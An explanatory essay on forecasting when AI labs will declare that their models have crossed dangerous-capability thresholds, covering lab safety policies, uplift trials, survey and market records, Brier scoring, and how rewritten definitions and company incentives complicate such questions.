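# Forecasting AI Questions That Only Lab Insiders Can Answer

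## What does an AI lab know about dangerous capabilities that outsiders do not?

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems on their own. Governments and safety researchers want the results early, and forecasters try to predict them, but most of the evidence stays inside the companies. Anthropic acknowledges in the summary of its post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

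The labs organise their testing around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in a lab's safety policy or in law, at which the lab must provide stronger safeguards or reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such safety policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with these policies when Anthropic's was at version 2.2. Anthropic's policy is now at version 3.4.

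### What the thresholds look like

OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons among other dangers and has two levels, High and Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if its "meaningful counterfactual assistance" would let novices, meaning people with some basic technical training in a relevant field, produce a biological or chemical threat that is already known. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the same people could do with the tools of 2021.

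Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, has a very similar threshold. It covers AI systems that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and to deploy them. Anthropic's 2025 tests compared the model's help with the tools of 2023. OpenAI's baseline is older, so a model could look more dangerous against it than against Anthropic's.

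Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced one for harmful manipulation. *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) paraphrased it as covering models "with powerful manipulative capabilities" that someone could misuse to change what people believe and do, at scale and in high-stakes settings. In version 3.1, the current edition of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the company added another type of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in some domains.

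### How a lab decides

None of these definitions contains a number, so staff at the lab have to turn "significantly help" into tests with pass marks and then interpret the results. A good example is the May 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its wording was close to that of the current threshold, and Anthropic's policy tied it to a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

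The first evidence came from automated tests. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling the threshold out, a score above 80% as ruling it in, and anything between as a reason for more evaluation. Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two models, scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on 17, short of the pass mark of 27, and an earlier model had beaten them on 18. A third test, on virology questions with images, was no longer useful because the previous model had already outscored the experts.

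The scores disagreed, and even agreement might not have settled much. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little danger, but one that does well may or may not add much, because nobody knows how closely a benchmark tracks real help to an attacker.

The next test was expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days on this, partly using a version of Claude with its refusals removed. The test had no pass mark, and the red-teamers gave their findings in a written report. They found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, along with critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding.

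The third layer was a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards off. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, which Anthropic reported as an "uplift" of 2.53 times. The uplift from the smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, was 1.70 times.

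Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic still called it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". That seems right for groups this small, because if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the 2.8 threshold.

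A written plan also doesn't show that someone could carry it out in a laboratory. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in a real lab that found no uplift, but the pilot had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so it was weak evidence either way. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 comparison of seven developers, lists only Anthropic's trial.

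After the tests, managers make a judgement. Under Anthropic's current policy, in-house experts draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision and tell the board afterwards. The board has to approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. It has become harder to base the judgement on test scores. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly argues that DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

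### What Anthropic did and did not say in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without having determined whether the model needed them. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote only that it "could not rule out the need". Anthropic explained in its announcement that its rules applied the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company added that it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

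After launching the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under stronger protections whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to practise. When it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 months later, outsiders could not tell from the activation alone how much it reflected the model and how much it reflected the earlier plan.

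In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had yet to release, met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It had reached that conclusion the night before. A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

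### What stays private, and for how long

A one-day delay is unusual. Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, assessing the danger from its models, including some used only internally. It also calls for a separate analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when staff start using the model.

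The public learned of "Model 2" when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered it in August. The model was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Models that never meet the policy's tests for inclusion in a risk report can stay private permanently.

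Labs usually publish internal test scores in the system card on release day, though some never come out. Anthropic withholds certain weapons-related thresholds and results because it considers them too sensitive, but it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. It also publishes nothing from the nuclear and radiological evaluations it runs with the US Department of Energy. It may redact trade secrets and training methods from its risk reports, provided it notes each redaction.

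AI labs have no set schedule for disclosing their training plans, so outsiders learn of them when an executive chooses to talk. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off training its next model until January.

Figures on how much AI speeds up a lab's own staff tend to reach outsiders weeks or months late. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development led by its Claude models, meaning that a person set the goal and checked the work while Claude did most of the rest. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Outsiders therefore learned of the rise about half a year after it began.

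Outsiders can also know a lab's estimate and still be unable to tell whether it is right. Anthropic had publicly estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about a 40-fold increase in staff productivity, roughly ten times the increase it was seeing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research guessed that a fivefold increase would be enough. Redwood wanted credible measurements from inside the lab, which only Anthropic can supply.

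A lab also has its own forecasts, which may be the most useful information for an outsider, but there is no schedule for releasing them. In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the High level for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders don't know how long the executives had expected this before they said so.

Insiders on this subject are the people who hold such information, including contractors and outside evaluators as well as lab employees. For example, Deloitte's graders knew the results of the 2025 trial before the public did.

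### Capability, belief and declaration

Forecasts go wrong when people confuse what a model can do, what the lab believes it can do, and what the lab declares.

A capable model can score low on a test if the testers don't draw out its best work. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

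People with the same data can disagree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers who had seen non-public data thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold in July 2026, although Anthropic had not said so.

A declaration is a lab's public statement that a model has met a threshold, or that the lab cannot rule this out. In its ASL-3 announcement, Anthropic said only that it could not rule this out. A declaration can also be based on models that do not exist yet. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its research-speed threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

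Most questions that forecasters can settle are about declarations, because a declaration is the only one of the three that everyone can see. Knowing some biology or computer security helps in predicting one, but it may help more to know the lab's release calendar, how cautious its management is, and whether it is about to rewrite the threshold. Labs sometimes rewrite thresholds after forecasters have written their questions.

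### How to score a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance that a given lab will make a declaration by the end of the year. A single outcome can't show whether 30% was right, but the outcomes of many forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures more than calibration. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

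Suppose there are ten questions about declarations, and four come true. An outsider who knows only the general rate says 40% every time. An insider says 80% on five of the questions, four of which come true, and 0% on the other five, none of which do. Both are perfectly calibrated. Their scores are far apart:

- Outsider: (4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.24
- Insider: (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8² + 5 × 0²) / 10 = 0.08

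The gap of 0.16 is what the inside information was worth, in Brier points.

Forecasters also get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Their report affects only the second term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For example, a forecaster who believes 30% has an expected score of 0.21 if they report 30% and 0.30 if they report 0%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

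Outsiders can gain some of what insiders know in three ways. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as an estimate of the event's probability, and insiders would move it if they traded. In structured expert elicitation, an organiser follows a fixed procedure to collect, check and combine probability judgements from chosen experts, some of whom may be insiders. Under mandatory disclosure, the law requires the lab to report what it has found, and outsiders base their estimates on that.

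## How well have outsiders forecast capability thresholds?

People without inside information have been forecasting labs' declarations for only a few years, but their record is a baseline for judging the three methods. Most of the forecasts that can be scored come from one survey. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demos about AI, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

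In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report on a survey that was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. They promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in their followers. Every question was optional. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so late respondents knew more than early ones.

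The sample was far from random. According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If anything, you would expect a group like this to predict that a lab would report dangerous capabilities sooner than it really would.

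### The questions about OpenAI's risk levels

Four questions concerned OpenAI's original 2023 Preparedness Framework. Under it, OpenAI rated its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, before accounting for any safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a specified rating by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Rating asked about | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
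|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| CBRN weapons | High or higher | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Void | – |

Published accounts conflict on where the ratings stood when the survey began. Binksmith and colleagues write that OpenAI's o1-preview model had scored Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch reports Medium on CBRN and Low on cybersecurity. The wording of the questions fits Epoch's version, because a Medium rating on cybersecurity would have settled the cybersecurity question before anyone forecast it. The discrepancy affects how to judge the 30% forecast on CBRN, since predicting a rise of one level in a year is much less bold than predicting a rise of two.

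The median respondent's average Brier score over the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The CBRN question accounts for almost two-thirds of the combined score.

Three questions are weak evidence, though. If the three medians had been the right probabilities and the events had been independent, all three would still have come true about 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). The average score would have been about 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so a result of 0.26 is unremarkable for a perfectly calibrated group. The events were hardly independent, since one company issued all the ratings in the same year.

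The score also depends on how one question was resolved. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and the new version tracks biological and chemical capability differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues therefore expected to declare the CBRN question ambiguous, but the final resolution was Yes. The score would have been 0.14, averaged over the other two questions, if they had declared it ambiguous, and 0.12, averaged over all three, if it had resolved No. The new framework also dropped persuasion, which voided the question about it, and the same can happen to any question built on a lab's own categories.

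### How the same people did on public numbers

The survey also asked for the best score that any AI would reach on five public benchmarks by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
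| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the medians were almost exactly right, partly by luck. On FrontierMath, the median before the o3 announcement was around 30% below the final result and the median after it was around 10% too high, so the errors partly cancelled. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch thinks other models might have done better if someone had tested them.

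Respondents' wider views about AI made little difference to their accuracy. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

The big miss was on Cybench, where the forecast was off by 20 points. Epoch's author read the few dozen written explanations that respondents gave and guessed that some had reasoned from how hard the benchmark sounded instead of extrapolating the trend, while others had expected labs to keep quiet about high scores because a model that does well on a cybersecurity test invites scrutiny. Respondents also started from an out-of-date score. The survey gave the best existing result as 35%, but the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

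Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and 70% for Cybench, so most respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been, even on the benchmark where the median was furthest off.

Forecasters did much worse on revenue, which companies know before outsiders do. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% confidence ranges contained it.

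Part of this error came from old data. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch later put the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent was in effect predicting 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. So the old data explains roughly two-fifths of the miss, and respondents' underestimate of sales growth explains the rest.

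### Did respondents lack information or misjudge the technology?

The threshold questions are harder to divide, because a benchmark forecast estimates a quantity, while a forecast of "30%" gives the probability of an event. We therefore can't say whether missing a Cybench score by 20 points is better or worse than giving 30% to something that happened.

Still, the timing suggests that inside information would have helped with cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's Deep Research system reached Medium on cybersecurity and its o3-mini model reached Medium on autonomy, both less than three months after the survey closed and before the framework changed in April 2025. OpenAI staff testing those models over the winter could probably have given much higher probabilities than 60% and 65%. If they had given 95% on both questions, their average Brier score would have been close to zero, compared with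 0.14 for the survey's median. Respondents had the right idea about the technology in these two areas, and seeing the test results might have made them more confident.

Epoch says respondents got CBRN wrong because they misjudged the technology. Under the old framework, a model could be rated High either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving novices much the same help that the current High threshold describes. Many respondents argued that truly new threats would be hard for a model, and Epoch's author agrees. These respondents also doubted that models would give meaningful help to non-experts. Epoch says this second view turned out to be wrong because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar", and adds that biology experts and forecasters with excellent records made a similar mistake in a separate study.

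I would trust that explanation less than the others, because GPT-5.2 probably didn't settle the question.

 

OpenAI had released two other models, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with extra safeguards months earlier. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists both among the models that companies "proactively released" with enhanced safety measures. OpenAI said at GPT-5's launch that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, as quoted in *AI and Biological Risk*, an essay on the blog Forecasting AI Futures.

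OpenAI's High rating was therefore precautionary, much like Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. A respondent could have been right that mid-2025 models gave novices little real help and still have received the full 0.49 penalty. The essay, written after GPT-5 came out, said AI had probably not yet reached the novice threshold and gave a median date of late 2025.

Respondents seem to have misjudged how a lab acts when it is unsure. Some thought OpenAI had a reason to under-report rising risk, but OpenAI applied its High safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary. Epoch treats the expectation of under-reporting as a small part of the explanation, since it should have lowered forecasts in every risk area, not just this one. This analysis is based only on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts.

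OpenAI's own expectations would have helped respondents too, and the company soon published them, but the survey had already closed. In the system card for Deep Research, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future.

### Few people forecast thresholds on public platforms

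Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people submit probabilities without betting, could keep updating their forecasts, but hardly any did. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), a copy of the survey's CBRN question, had nine forecasters and stood at 40%, with a range of 25% to 65%. At another time Metaculus showed 10% for the same question, and *AI and Biological Risk* recorded 65% for it after GPT-5's release. The copies of the survey's cybersecurity and autonomy questions had eight and six forecasters, respectively. A Harvard student group's Metaculus copy of the cybersecurity question had ten forecasters, who put it at 90%.

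Questions about AI in general are far more popular. On Metaculus, 143 people forecast *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, and about 1,800 have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive.

Manifold is a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana. Its question *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* covered announcements before the end of 2025. The market probability was 59% with 20 traders, 72% with 27 and 89% with 36. By that last point, people had traded a total of 1,845 mana on the question. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, so two new users could have matched that total.

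The market's creator required Anthropic to make the claim "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, the creator planned to settle the market as Yes the next morning, but decided to wait after another user pointed out that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold. *AI and Biological Risk* later recorded a price of 37% on a question with the same title. Anthropic's announcement had been public for months by then, so judging what counts as hedging mattered more to a trader than knowing biology.

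The markets on ASL-4, Anthropic's next level up, were smaller still:

- Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, on an announcement by the end of 2025, had nine traders and 286 mana of trading. It stood at 6%.
- Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* had five traders and 884 mana. It gave 50% for "before H1 2028" and 48% for "before H2 2028".

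The two prices in the second pair cannot both be right, because anything that happens before the earlier date also happens before the later one. A trader could have profited by correcting them, but the sums were too small for anyone to bother. All of these markets were thin, meaning they had so few traders or so little money that one modest trade would move the price. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, on AI self-improvement, had three traders.

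Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* was a market on when Anthropic would finish training its first ASL-3 model, a date that only the company's staff could know at the time. The date training ended counted, regardless of when Anthropic disclosed it. The market attracted 13 traders and 1,126 mana.

### Cotra's forecasts and the questions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the 2025 survey. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she "did fine" on OpenAI's risk levels and was somewhat too bullish on benchmarks. Her worst mistake was on revenue, which the companies knew before outsiders did. She forecast about $17 billion and wrote that she "completely bombed" the question.

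In January 2026 Cotra made new forecasts about ten tasks, from playing Pokémon to organising a wedding. By August she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). None of the ten tasks concerned a lab's threshold. Her closest January forecast was a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, but it concerned the capability itself rather than a lab's declaration. She defined near-full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace.

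AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the survey's subjects as benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion, with no mention of labs' risk levels. One question asks how quickly METR's "time horizon" is doubling, based on data up to December 31, 2026. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copied the question and drew 63 traders and about 41,000 mana in trading, more than 40 times as much as the market on when Anthropic would reach ASL-4. Its traders put 70% on a doubling time below four and a half months.

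When the survey's respondents made their forecasts at the start of 2025, the open question was whether any model would reach Medium. The labs' ratings kept rising after that. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, describes OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Five months later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical.

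One live forecast on thresholds comes from FutureSearch, a company whose AI system researches and writes forecasts. In November 2026, its *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* gave a 78% chance that this would happen before May 21, 2027. A formal statement that a model has crossed a next-tier threshold would count, as would switching on equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's declaration earlier that month did not count because it applied to the company as a whole and named no model.

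FutureSearch bases its forecast mostly on Anthropic's calendar. Anthropic's next risk report is due around February 2027, and the company has set January deadlines for new monitoring and for a framework on the pace of AI development. FutureSearch gives less weight to test results on weapons and hacking. It says the main risk to its forecast is that Anthropic will delay, or will introduce the safeguards but call them a policy update.

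## What exactly should a threshold question ask, and who decides the answer?

For nearly all the threshold questions people have forecast, the company being forecast also supplies the answer. The survey's questions depended on what OpenAI reported, and Manifold's market on the date of ASL-4 settles "as reported by Anthropic". Under Anthropic's own policy, the company will likewise consider its threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

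A forecast on such a question mixes a guess about the model with several guesses about the company.

### From a crossing to a declaration

Before a lab can declare a real crossing, a model has to cross the threshold, the lab has to detect it, and managers have to decide to announce it before the deadline. A lab may also make a declaration as a precaution when no model has crossed. Reading "|" as "given", the probability of a declaration by some date is:

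P(declared) = P(crossed) × P(detected | crossed) × P(declared | detected) + P(not crossed) × P(declared | not crossed)

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab's model will cross a threshold this year. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the lab will detect the crossing in time and, if it does detect it, a 70% chance that it will announce the crossing. If no model crosses the threshold, there is a 15% chance of a precautionary declaration.

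0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.336 + 0.06 = 0.396

So a 40% forecast of a declaration can go with a 60% chance of a crossing. But it could also come from a more cautious lab with a weaker model, and someone who saw only the two labs' declaration forecasts couldn't tell them apart. Suppose the cautious lab's model has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, detection and announcement are each 90% likely if it does, and a precautionary declaration is 30% likely if it doesn't. The chance of a declaration is then 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.402, or about 40%.

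The forecaster should also update differently on each lab's announcement. A declaration by the first lab should raise the probability of a crossing from 60% to 85% (0.336 / 0.396), while one by the cautious lab should raise it only from 20% to 40%. If the first lab says nothing all year, the probability falls to 44%, so its silence is weak evidence that no crossing occurred.

The formula leaves out the case where a model has crossed the threshold and the lab's tests have missed it, but the lab makes a precautionary declaration anyway. If the chance of a declaration in that case is 15%, including it would add only 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.15, or about two percentage points. It could matter more in practice, because labs take precautions precisely when their tests are inconclusive.

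### Labs remove and rewrite their categories

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, which voided the survey's question about it, and the category hasn't come back. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as tracked categories. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is now the closest substitute, but it is defined differently and a different company decides when a model has met it.

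Rewriting a threshold can do more damage than removing it, because the question stays open while its meaning changes. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, "ASL-3" could describe a model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". In October 2024, Anthropic changed the term to mean a group of safeguards. It also demoted its autonomy threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing, because it had decided that those abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

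This caused trouble for Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, a market on whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason a system qualified. In May 2025 the creator had to rewrite the criteria based on Anthropic's newer policy. Misuse now meant the company's weapons threshold, and autonomy meant either its AI research threshold or its test on software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

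The creator of Manifold's market on an ASL-4 announcement by the end of 2025 quoted Anthropic's 2023 policy, which described the level as "not yet defined", so traders were betting on something that had no criteria. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but dropped that commitment in March 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article by a freelance journalist, criticised the company for dropping it when Claude Opus 4 came out. Anthropic replied that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. The journalist answered that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was approaching ASL-4. Those tests would have been the most useful part for anyone writing a forecast question.

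The creator of Manifold's market on the date of AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) listed three thresholds from Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The new version uses AI Safety Levels only for protections Anthropic already has. For more capable future models, it describes the kind of safety argument a developer should make instead of listing the controls for each level. The market offers dates up to the end of 2030, but Anthropic may now never announce ASL-4, whatever its models can do.

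Anthropic published four more versions between April and July 2026, and two of them changed the threshold for automated AI research. The July version excluded cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace of progress stays flat. Anthropic also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A question written in May about "Anthropic's automated research threshold" would have meant something slightly different by August, even if the models had not changed.

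A company can rewrite a policy in good faith. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Forecasters can guard against later changes by saving a copy of the definition and basing the question on that copy.

### The argument over Manifold's ASL-3 market

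When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, the creator of Manifold's ASL-3 market did not settle it as Yes, having ruled out hedged announcements in advance. The creator planned to wait for Anthropic's final determination, but under the rules the market would settle as No if there was no qualifying announcement by the end of 2025.

There was a decent case for Yes. Some traders were waiting for Anthropic to call a model "ASL-3", but since October 2024 its policy had used that term for a set of safeguards instead. Activating those safeguards was the closest equivalent. The written rule still favours No, because the question's creator had excluded hedged statements and Anthropic had clearly hedged.

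That answer would not help anyone using the market to track danger, because it would group Opus 4, which Anthropic thought was too close to call, with a model that was nowhere near the threshold.

The traders disagreed about whether precautionary declarations count. In the invented example, leaving them out lowers the forecast only from 39.6% to 33.6%. In Anthropic's case, the answer depended entirely on whether they counted, because the company had made no other kind. Even so, Manifold's price was 89% at one point after the announcement.

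Another creator on the same site made the opposite choice and counted Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. *When will Anthropic first train an AI system*, a market on when Anthropic's first ASL-3 model finished training, would settle on the date Opus 4 finished. The creator planned a poll to estimate that date, but put it off for three months in case Anthropic reversed its provisional decision.

### A declaration that names no model

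In November 2026, Anthropic declared that the company as a whole had met its automated-research threshold. A day earlier, as Zinner points out, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy has two routes to the threshold. The first is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. That pace depends on a series of models, so there may be no single model that meets the threshold.

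FutureSearch gave a 78% probability to a question that requires a statement that "a model" has crossed one of three thresholds: automated AI research, the next tier up for weapons, or the next tier up for cyberattacks. That wording leaves out company-level assessments, which Anthropic had just used. FutureSearch notes that Anthropic increasingly assesses automated research this way, which makes a declaration about a single model less likely.

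FutureSearch thinks the most likely route to a Yes is for Anthropic to activate "equivalent next-tier safeguards". But Anthropic no longer publishes a list of controls for each future level, so someone will have to decide what is equivalent. Launching its planned monitoring system in January could result in a Yes if Anthropic calls the system a response to the threshold, or a No if it calls it a policy update.

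FutureSearch says Mythos 5.2 is below the next cyber tier because it lacks autonomous, novel offensive abilities, and below the next weapons tier because it still makes errors of scientific judgement. The 78% is mostly a forecast of what Anthropic will publish and how it will word it. Reading it as a 78% chance of a much more dangerous model by May would be a serious mistake.

### When the people who decide have a stake

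At Anthropic, the same two executives make the final decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold and propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Anthropic can publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect. The company can therefore choose when to decide, how to word the decision and, with the board's approval, what the threshold means, all without breaking any rule.

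Declaring that a model has crossed a threshold can commit a company to delaying development. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable". If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This gives managers a reason to avoid declaring a crossing. But a declaration can also earn a company credit for caution and protect it from accusations that it hid a risk.

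Going public adds to both pressures. *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that Anthropic filed its company-level declaration on November 10, nine days before a share offering that raised more than $81 billion. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, but an alarming statement may put them off. There is no public evidence that the offering changed what Anthropic declared or when, but a forecaster that month still needed to consider the influence of securities lawyers as well as the AI models.

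Staff who bet on the result create a different problem, because they may be able to change it. If an employee only knows that a declaration is coming and buys Yes contracts, the price becomes more accurate. But an employee who is helping to prepare the announcement could buy 10,000 No contracts at 60 cents each. Each contract pays $1 if there is no declaration by December 31, so if the employee then delays publication until January 2, they make $4,000. The market might even get a good Brier score despite the manipulation, because the employee's trades pushed the price towards the outcome that the employee caused.

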